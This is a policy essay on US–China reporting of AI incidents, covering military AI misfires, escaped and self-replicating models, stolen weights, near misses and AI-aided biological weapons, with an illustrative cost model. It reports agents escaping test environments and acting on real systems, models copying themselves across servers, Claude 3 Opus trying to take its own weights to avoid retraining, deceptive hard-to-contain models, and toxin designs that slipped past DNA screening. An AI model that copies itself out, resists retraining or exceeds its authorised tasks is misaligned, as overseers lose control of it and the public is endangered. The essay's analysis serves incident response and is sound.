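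The argument has some force for military AI. An American admiral might be more willing to send a half-tested swarm of drones into the South China Sea if a call to Beijing could excuse whatever it did. The United States would also be the source state more often than China, though each would want a warning from the other. But the argument holds only if a commander expects Beijing to accept the excuse, and the experience of 1999 gives little reason to expect that. China has also not kept American forces away from its coast by leaving the telephone unanswered.

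China does not object to notifications in principle. It exchanges notices of missile launches with Russia, and it gave Washington some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the greater difficulty is that Chinese officials are not used to exchanging routine messages without constant oversight from their superiors. They suggest that the nuclear powers first get used to exchanging launch notices and then build a shared network for other messages.

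Elmgren and Koh likewise want the AI channel to be narrow, in routine use and under civilian control, so that it survives political quarrels. The evidence for the first two features is fairly good. The risk reduction centres have survived a major war, while the hotline for China's leaders, which exists mainly for crises, failed in several of them.

The evidence that civilian channels last longer than military ones is weak. When China retaliated for Pelosi's visit, it cancelled three sets of military talks but also suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation, including on drug trafficking and climate change. The Russian risk reduction centre belongs to the Defence Ministry. Godek and Elmgren's own model is a military forum, the maritime safety talks that the United States and China agreed on in 1998. China cancelled those talks in 2022 and resumed them in 2024. A civilian channel also adds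 a step when a weapon has just misfired, because whoever receives the warning must then call the officers who could hold their fire.

### When a military AI system makes a mistake

Military AI could fail in several ways that a rival might take for an attack, and each calls for a different message:

| Failure | What the rival sees | What to tell it at once | What the source state would rather keep |
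|---|---|---|---|
| A drone fires without an order | A strike on its ship or aircraft | Nobody ordered the strike; where the other drones are; they have stopped flying | Sensor data and targeting software |
| A cyber system enters the wrong military network | An intruder of unknown purpose | Which connections to cut; the operation has ended | How the system got in |
| An AI system misidentifies a target | A deliberate strike or boarding | The identification was wrong; forces are withdrawing | Where the intelligence came from |

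In each case, the source state mainly wants to deny intent. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the new channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary arrangement that helps rivals understand each other better, and notes that the channel has no means of verification. The receiving state would therefore have to take a denial largely on trust.

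The inequality can include this. Let *b* be the chance that the rival receives the warning in time and believes it. A warning then saves the source state *b·M* instead of the whole of *M*. Suppose an AI-guided drone has hit a rival's patrol ship and that, on the same illustrative scale as before, *M* is 100. The rival already knows about the strike, so *d* is 1, and the penalty for hiding the cause is 20. A short denial gives away secrets worth 5 and brings a punishment of 30. The source state gains by warning if

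*b* × 100 + 20 > 5 + 30

which is true whenever *b* is above 15%. The stakes are so high that even a rather unconvincing denial is worth sending. But with a link that takes two days to arrange, *b* could fall close to zero, and the source state would then do better to say nothing. An unreliable line therefore discourages warnings as well as delaying them. The source state could make a public announcement instead, as India and China eventually did, but the public demands for an apology or retaliation would increase *S*.

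Technical evidence, such as the drone's logs, can make the denial more believable, but it might also show a rival how the drone chooses its targets. If the logs raised *b* from 30% to 50%, the source state would gain another 20. If they also raised *V* from 5 to 40, it would lose more than it gained. The American envoy's detailed briefing in 1999 suggests that such evidence might add little credibility.

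Actions can be more persuasive than logs, and they reveal less. The 1971 agreement required the owner of a stray weapon to try to destroy it. Similarly, a government that had lost control of a drone could tell its rival where the drone was and invite it to shoot the drone down. It could also ground every drone of the same type, which the rival could partly confirm by radar and satellite. A government attacking on purpose would be reluctant to do either. A government that had lost control of a cyber system could take fewer visible actions, but it could promptly send a list of connections to cut, which would let the rival test the warning itself.

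Mistakes about intrusions could also escalate the fastest. American and Chinese experts warned in September that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). They proposed declaring nuclear systems off limits, keeping humans in control of consequential cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for autonomous AI incidents (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*). Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that some networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and that American policy leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. An intrusion unrelated to nuclear weapons might therefore reach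 a network where *M* is enormous.

Al-Sayed also argues that the risk reduction centres are an imperfect model for AI, because they pass on information that governments produce themselves, while companies hold most of the information about advanced models. This objection is weaker for weapons, because the armed forces operate the drone and will usually know within minutes that it has fired. They may need the developer's help to find out why, but the first message can leave out the cause.

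### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command used a language model to prepare an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials cancelled the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). That article relayed a CNN report based on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the false report "almost started a war".

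There is no public sign that Washington told Beijing about the incident before CNN reported it, and it had little reason to. Once the operation was called off, China had nothing to mistake for an attack, and a warning would have revealed that the Americans were watching the ship and trusting a chatbot to judge its cargo. It was the kind of near miss that governments keep to themselves, like the false alarm of 1979. If American forces had boarded the ship, *M* would have risen sharply. Washington would then have had to persuade Beijing that software was to blame, much as it had earlier blamed an outdated map.

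Officers and officials were involved at every stage, so the human control that both governments now recommend would not by itself have prevented the mistake. After the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions using AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent first applied this to "any" military decision and then spoke of "major" military actions. The two governments do not appear to have published a joint text that settles which they meant. The first version might cover a patrol drone that fires at a small boat, but the second might not.

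The agreement could reduce accidents if both armed forces follow it. But it also complicates the warning, because a government that reported that its drone had fired on its own would be admitting that it had broken its president's promise, which would increase *S*. If it said instead that an officer had approved the shot on faulty AI advice, the strike would look more deliberate. Negotiators could ease the problem by agreeing that a prompt report of a malfunction will not count as a breach.

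Rival governments would also have to agree on what to report. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Washington and Beijing have not settled which incidents call for a warning or how the recipient should react. Either government could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack even if the hotline worked. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement was also imprecise, because it left each government to judge what might create a risk of war. But few officers would dispute that a missing warhead was serious. An AI system's odd behavior is harder to judge, because the system may have malfunctioned, followed a bad instruction or done what its operators wanted.

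A usable criterion would have to depend on facts an officer can establish before anyone has found the cause. Governments could require notice whenever a military system has fired, crossed a border or entered a foreign network without an authorised order, or has done so because of an identification its operators now know to be wrong. The Indian missile would have met that test as soon as it crossed into Pakistan, but the Chinese ship would have met it only if the Americans had gone aboard.

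## Models that escape or copy themselves

An escaped AI model can leave a working copy on every computer it passes through, so how much a government gains by warning its rival depends on how far the copies have spread. Engineers may catch the attempt inside the laboratory, or discover a copy on a rented server elsewhere in the country. Copies may already be running in the rival's territory, or in dozens of countries. The rival can do more to help as the copies spread farther, but it may also want to keep a model that is better than its own.

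### How well models can copy themselves

Early tests of whether models can copy themselves gave conflicting results. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave a model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen series direct access to a second computer, and it set up a working copy of itself there in 70% of attempts. The results from *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), were more reassuring. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights out, starting copies on new machines, and keeping them running for a long time. Five leading models attempted 86 tasks and succeeded at many components, but none posed a credible threat. Scores on AISI's tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though AISI cautioned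 that the improvement appeared only in controlled, simplified environments.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies they reviewed had conflicting results. Their review covers only models available up to mid-2025, and newer results have made it out of date.

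In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole process together. They gave each agent one instruction, to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a complete AI model there. They counted an attempt as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

| Model | Successes, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
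| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Anthropic released Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 only nine months apart. However, the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Their scores measure how well they could spread a model once they had the files, but not the hardest step for a closed model, getting its weights out of the company. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

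The servers were easy targets without normal defences, and the researchers told each agent where to find them. A copy also needs a machine with powerful chips, and Air and colleagues think finding one on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle for an escaped model. A November study, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), tested the narrower skill of writing a program that copies itself. Five frontier models and two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters each wrote one whose copies could make further copies. None of the smaller models that the researchers ran on their own computers did.

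These results measure ability and are weak evidence of inclination. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. Air and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents which indicated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5% without those documents.

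Developers' reports on their newest models deal more with whether agents stay within their instructions than with whether they can copy themselves. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI built a test in which an agent faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

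Anthropic's safety policy also no longer lists self-replication among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI's has moved it to a research category that cannot delay a release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication but did not publish the results. So neither government can count on published tests to show that a model at home, let alone abroad, has become able to escape.

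### Agents that have left their tests

Several agents got out of their test environments this summer. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI recognised them as its own only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. For a time, then, OpenAI could not have told the American government that there was anything to report. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during tests.

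On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers and found that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records. That is well within the 15 days Californian law normally allows, but slow given that a model can move across three continents in under three hours.

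The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of these incidents at the second level of its scale for loss of control and asked what standards of disclosure should apply. But leaving a test is a smaller failure than self-exfiltration. The published accounts do not describe any model copying its weights elsewhere, so whoever was running the agents could still stop them by switching off their own machines. The developer cannot stop a model this way once a copy of its weights is running on someone else's computer.

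### Four stages of an escape

The inequality needs one more term here. Let *W* be the source state's loss if the rival obtains a working copy of the model. A warning is responsible for that loss only so far as the rival would not have found the copy anyway. A cautious government would assume that its rival keeps any copy it finds. The values below are again illustrative, with *W* set at 60:

| How far the failure has gone | Cost of silence | Cost of warning | Best choice |
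|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt that engineers stop in the laboratory | 0 + 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 15 + 10 = 25 | Stay silent |
| A copy outside the developer's control, still in the source state | 40 × 0.05 + 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 | 15 + 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 31 | Stay silent |
| A copy on a computer in the rival's territory | 60 × 0.5 + 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 43 | 15 + 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 61 | Stay silent |
| Copies spreading across many countries | 100 × 0.4 + 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 61 | 15 + 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 37 | Warn |

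The rival can do nothing about an attempt that has already failed, and only a little about a copy that is still in the source state, where that state's police can seize the server and order the cloud company to hand over its records. The rival could ask its own cloud companies to watch for a new customer with matching files, or trace a payment the model sent through one of its banks.

To be useful, such a request would have to describe what the companies should look for, and even a basic description would reveal something about the model. Large file transfers are one of the few signs of a copying model that defenders can see. In Palisade's tests, a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters was about 119 gigabytes, so Chinese analysts could estimate the size of an unreleased American model from a request that gave the size of the missing files. China's intelligence service would also learn that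 a copy was outside the laboratory's defences, so the table adds a one-in-ten chance that the warning leads to a theft.

This stage may not last long. When a developer discovers that a model's weights have escaped, it may not know whether they are on one server or a hundred. With these values, the source state loses 25 by warning if the copy is still at home and gains 24 if copies have already spread widely. It should therefore warn at once if it thinks they have more likely than not spread widely, even before anyone has found a copy abroad.

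If a copy is in the rival's territory, only the rival's police can lawfully seize the machine it runs on, and its investigators can find out who rented the server, how the bill was paid and which other accounts used the same money. Those records may lead to copies that the source state has not found. Without *W*, the government would clearly gain by warning, 43 against 25, so the decision depends on whether the rival would keep the model.

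The rival's help matters most at the last stage. The temptation also matters least then, because the rival will probably get a copy whatever the source state does. Air and colleagues stress that a spreading model can't be shut down from one place, so people have to disable every copy. In their tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If each copy tried once an hour and a third of the attempts succeeded, one copy would become about 18 in ten hours and about 1,000 in a day, as long as the copies kept finding easy targets. The median company takes ten days to notice an intruder. Real targets would be harder to find, but a warning that arrived after a week could still be nearly worthless.

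The rival's share of the work, *r*, depends on how many of the copies run on its machines. A large model needs expensive chips, many of which are in American and Chinese data centres. A small model could run undetected on far more computers, in countries that neither government can search, so *r* would be lower and warning only the rival would help less. The source state would still gain from the warning as long as the rival could avert more than 16% of the loss.

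### Whether the rival would keep the copy

The address of an infected server is usually the safest detail to include in a warning. But if the server holds the weights of a model better than any the recipient has, sharing the address reveals where to find one of the source state's most valuable secrets.

The rival could both help and exploit the warning. Its engineers could save the model's files and then disconnect the server, which would stop the model from spreading. Beijing could truthfully report that the copy was no longer running, and Washington would have no way to check whether anyone had kept the weights. After the 2001 collision near Hainan, China held the American spy plane for three months and then returned it in pieces. A rival that returned a model's files could still keep a complete copy, which China could not do with the plane.

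A rival government would have good reasons to keep a strong model that escaped. An escaped copy comes without the limits that its developer puts on customers, and whoever holds the weights can train away its refusals. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It assessed GPT-6 Astra against this definition before release. Any intelligence service would want a model that met the definition. The rival's laboratories could also use the model to train their own.

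The rival has some reasons to hesitate before keeping the copy. The model has just escaped its developer's control and might do so again. Cautious officials might also wonder whether the Americans had planted it with a hidden flaw. But files that nobody is running do no harm, and engineers could study the model on computers with no outside connection. The rival might fear that Washington would stop sending warnings, but that fear is a weak restraint because Washington might never learn that the copy had survived.

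Open-weight models of similar strength would remove most of this temptation, because anyone could download one instead of stealing it. With the other values unchanged, the source state gains by warning about a copy in the rival's territory whenever *W* is below 30. If *W* were 10, it would lose 31 by warning and 43 by staying silent. But public weights also reduce *L*, because one more copy adds less danger when everyone can already run an equally strong model. The danger it does add comes mainly from nobody directing it. With no temptation, the source state would still gain by warning as long as it expected to lose more than 24 from the loose copy.

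The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's tests and easily beat the American models of a year earlier, but its success rate was less than half that of Opus 4.6. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best public ones. They are further behind unreleased models such as Anthropic's Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The models most able to escape are therefore also the ones a rival would most like to keep. *W* shrinks as open models catch up, but a warning delayed until then would come months too late.

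A single foreign copy therefore fails the role-swap test, at least for now. If a Chinese model with public weights copied itself to a server in Virginia, Beijing would lose nothing by letting American engineers have the files, and would gain by reporting the incident. If an unreleased American model reached a server in Shanghai, Washington would have good reason to keep quiet. China also has closed models, so the difference is one of degree, but an agreement to report every foreign copy would bring more reports from Beijing than from Washington.

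Washington could try to avoid the problem by contacting the Chinese hosting company directly. The company would probably have to tell its government, though, and an order to delete the files would show how much they mattered. American agencies could instead break into the server and delete the copy. Chinese engineers who noticed would see an attack by a foreign state, and a later warning would be much harder to believe.

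### When criminals take the weights

Stolen weights look like a similar problem, and an agreement might well cover both. A theft, like other crimes, is less embarrassing to report than an accident, which lowers *S*.

The other considerations mostly favour keeping quiet about a theft. Thieves hide a file and look for a buyer, so the copies do not multiply by the hour and the rival's help is less urgent. The rival's police could trace payments or arrest the thieves, but the weights might already have been sold on. Worse, the rival's intelligence service would learn from the warning that a valuable model was for sale. If the source state suspects that the rival ordered the theft, a warning would also risk alerting the culprit to the investigation. A government has a stronger reason to warn its rival if it learns that the thieves plan attacks in both countries, since it could describe the plot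 without helping anyone find the files.

Companies may also be slow to notice unauthorised access. The Next Web reported that contractors had such access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview for about two weeks before an outside tip exposed it. They did not take the model's weights, but if they had, two weeks would have been ample time to sell a copy.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The most detailed attempt to decide which AI incidents should cross borders is Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They put eight criteria in order, which work roughly like this:

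1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? If not, officials discard it.
2. Is the system in a field that the rules exclude? The proposal excludes none.
3. Has one of three triggers occurred? The first is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is the loss of the weights of a model that would significantly help people misuse it, if nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained. The third is a developer that cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system. Any of them means immediate escalation.
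4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, officials add up the harm.
5. Has it done severe or catastrophic harm, the top two of five levels?
6. Do other countries have to help contain it?
7. Has it done permanent harm with consequences abroad?
8. Was it a near miss that reveals a danger elsewhere?

A "yes" to the fifth or seventh criterion leads to escalation, in which other countries mobilise to respond. A "yes" to the sixth can lead to escalation or to an alert, which is only for passing on information or offering help. A near miss can lead to an alert at most.

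The third criterion works like the short list of diseases that governments must always report to WHO. Gomez and colleagues defend it on the grounds that a developer can see its weights leave but not what happens to them next, while the police or hospital that eventually sees the harm doesn't know where it began. If the rules wait for confirmed harm, the warning comes after the harm has spread. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that there is little time to intervene. California's SB 53 can prompt a warning too late because it generally counts an escape only once someone has been hurt.

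They also want officials to assume the worst until they know more. Recovery from an incident has four layers: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and repairing the damage to society. If control is permanently lost, the framework treats the later layers as unrecoverable too. Assuming the worst suits an escaping model, because an hour's delay can permanently rule out some options, but it also makes false alarms more likely.

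Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten real or alleged incidents. Five warranted escalation, including a cyber-espionage campaign that used Claude and the mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok. Two warranted an alert: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. They discarded three, including an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed.

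The test is useful but small, and different assessors might have judged some cases differently. The researchers also applied their framework inconsistently, discarding a case of military targeting as out of scope although the framework excludes no field. More importantly for escapes, none of the ten incidents involved the loss of a model's weights. The argument for reporting such losses early is sound, but it rests on reasoning about what each party can see, and the test adds little to it.

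When applied to the four stages of an escape, the criteria and the inequality lead to different conclusions about a copy that is still in the source state. Under the third criterion, it would be escalated at once if the model was dangerous and nobody had contained the copy, but by the inequality, the source state does better to stay silent. Gomez and colleagues ask when international coordination would help, while the inequality tests whether the reporting government would gain. A government could reasonably follow their advice by telling its allies, but not its rival, about the missing weights.

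A rule agreed in advance could still change the rival's position. If both governments had promised to report every uncontained loss of weights, hiding one would break a specific commitment, and the penalty *P* would rise. But the chance of discovery in the example is only 20%, so even with a penalty of 100, the expected loss from silence would be 22, still less than 31.

### Failures that stay in the building

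Gomez and colleagues set two conditions for near misses. The incident must have been capable of causing severe or catastrophic harm, and the same failure must plausibly threaten other developers' AI systems or systems in other countries. If only one company's model has the fault, they would leave it to that company or its government. An escape attempt that engineers stopped could meet both conditions, since many laboratories use similar training methods and the same open-source software.

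Three days after Washington announced the incident channel, a case tested whether anyone would report such a failure. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had much stronger internal models, which had proved hard to contain or control in tests.

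There is no public sign that Washington told Beijing about any of this through the channel. It had little to add to what Beijing could read in the news, except the details a competitor would most want, such as how the model deceived its testers and what it could do. The definitions would not have required a report either. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) classes Anthropic's Model 2 as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm has occurred.

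American companies have nevertheless published information that a government would be unlikely to tell a rival. In August, Anthropic described Model 2, which it does not plan to release, in a 186-page risk report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had revealed alarming information that it "did not have to disclose", but added that readers have to presume it did not leave out the worst. Such openness can help a company by reassuring regulators, customers and its own staff. The US government would get much less of that benefit from a private message to Beijing.

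Staff and journalists also make American near misses harder to hide than the table's 10% chance of discovery implies. Suppose the chance is 60%, and that a leak would reveal the same secrets and bring the same punishment as a warning. A warning would then add only 40% of 25, or 10, to the government's expected losses. With a penalty of 20 for hiding the failure, silence would add 60% of 20, or 12, so the government would narrowly gain by reporting. But a rival would have little basis for punishing silence about an accident that hurt nobody and that no agreement clearly covers. With a penalty of 5, silence would add only 3, and the government would lose by reporting.

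Chinese laboratories publish less about their internal failures than American ones do, so a duty to report near misses might demand more of China than of the United States. American officials would learn about failures they could not otherwise have discovered, while the reports China received would often just add detail to what the press had already covered. The usual worry is the opposite, that the leader in AI has the most to lose by reporting.

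The best reason to tell a rival about a near miss is that its laboratories may be about to repeat the mistake, with consequences for everyone. Suppose that an escape from a Chinese laboratory would do the United States 100 units of harm, and that an American warning would halve the danger. With the table's values for a failed attempt, Washington would gain by warning only if it put the chance of a Chinese escape at 46% or more. Few officials would put it that high after one incident in an American laboratory. If the attempt exposed a flaw in shared software, telling the software's maintainers would give much of the same protection without revealing the attempt.

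## Discoveries that AI makes biological weapons easier

A discovery about biological weapons is usually less urgent than an escaped model, because nobody has yet misused what the testers found, but it is harder to describe safely. How much a government can tell its rival depends on what has happened:

| Event | What the rival needs to know | What it could misuse | Would the source state tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
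| A developer finds that its model gives dangerous help | That models of this strength need safeguards, and which stage of the work they make easier | The questions that drew out the help, and the answers | Seldom in private, though the developer may publish the main finding |
| Researchers find that AI designs slip past a safeguard | That the safeguard is weak, and how to get the repaired version | The designs that got through | Probably, through the companies that run the safeguard |
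| Investigators catch someone using AI to build a pathogen | Who it is, and whether people or material have crossed the border | The pathogen's design; how the investigators noticed | Yes for a terrorist, no for a scientist who may work for the rival |

### What tests and trials have found

Most of the public evidence on whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build comes from developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon, with potentially catastrophic results. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

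The newest results are for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Participants had 16 hours to solve a research problem with the model's help, first on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and second on rare earths. According to extracts quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of 16 participants in the first exercise and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

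Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, scored 58% on practical virology questions on which experts averaged 22%. But biologists who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with it gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but says it is hard to be fully confident. OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

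None of these tests shows whether a novice could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial that does. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of summer 2025 with their safety filters off. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

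Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that frequent wrong advice from the models contributed to the result, which many people had taken as proof that the need for hands-on skill protects the world from amateurs. In one task, participants had to choose materials from a supplied set, which is a problem a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The people who chose wrongly might have failed at the laboratory work anyway. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes, so the trial is now much better evidence about the models of 2025 than about those on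 sale today.

Developers began taking precautions before they had clear evidence. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make known weapons. OpenAI took a similar step that July. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

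This history makes a private warning less useful than it might seem. Uplift has grown gradually, and developers weigh mixed evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so there may be no particular day on which a government learns something it should report. The Chinese government can also read the developers' conclusions as soon as they are published. The US government may know little more, since no US policy requires anyone to assess models for these dangers, as Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out in September. Developers mainly hold back the questions and answers themselves, which no government would want to send to a rival.

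### How Microsoft repaired DNA screening

A flaw in a safeguard is easier to report, because somebody can fix it. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, many of which use software to compare each order with known toxins and pathogens. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this software would recognise toxins that AI had redesigned. The researchers, led by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, called the work the Paraphrase Project because the AI rewrote a protein much as a person might reword a sentence.

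Up to 100% of the AI-redesigned versions of ricin, a poison from castor beans, got past some DNA screening tools, according to Ticong (2025), in *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The experiment took place entirely on computers, so it did not show how many working toxins could get through. Many of the designs might have been harmless if anyone had made them.

Microsoft handled the discovery the way security companies handle software flaws. Before publishing, it told the US government and the makers of the screening software. The researchers and companies then worked "discreetly and rapidly" for ten months and sent a patch to DNA synthesis companies around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. The updated tools caught about 97% of the designs that the researchers thought most likely to work. A first account appeared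 in December 2024, and the journal *Science* published the full study in October 2025.

*Science* had rejected an earlier version of the paper because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025). Horvitz's solution was to entrust the sensitive material to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), with Microsoft funding the arrangement. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes it as a tiered system for both data and methods. Anyone can read the paper, but scientists who want more must apply to IBBIS, which decides how much each of them may see. *Science* had never published a paper on these terms before.

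It is unclear when Chinese synthesis companies learned of the problem. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors including two American DNA manufacturers, several American developers of screening software and IBBIS, which is based in Geneva. No Chinese company is known to have helped design the patch. But some Chinese manufacturers probably received it, because Microsoft says it went out globally, and GenScript, which makes much of its DNA in Nanjing, has long belonged to the industry's screening consortium.

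Leaving Chinese companies out would have been a mistake, because someone who wants dangerous DNA can order it from whichever company has the weakest screening and have it posted across a border. A flaw in a Chinese company's screening software endangers Americans, and vice versa, so each country gains when the other installs the patch. The message can also omit the designs that evaded screening. The flaw is one of the few biological findings that clearly pass the role-swap test, and governments don't need to discuss it as long as the companies trust whoever sends the patch.

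The process would have to be faster in an emergency, because the hole stayed open for ten months and the repair depended on nobody else finding it first. A weakness in a single company's model takes less time to repair. On 30 October this year, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models, gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra. With some of its outer safeguards switched off, an early version rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, and released the model on 17 November, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Beijing needed no warning about that weakness, because OpenAI fixed it before releasing the model to the public.

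### When the suspect may work for the rival

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. In May the company's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. A military research institute was to do the work. The request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other affected AI companies, but the platform's operator was back within days and began sending sensitive questions to models with weaker safeguards.

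Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions or accuse the scientists of intending harm. Experts disagreed about the cases. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, saw "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that the cases could not show whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. He added that the pathogens occur naturally and threaten public health, and that American military institutes also study infectious diseases. Scientists might also hide their location only to use a better AI research assistant. Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better, because none of it shows what anyone meant to do with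 the results.

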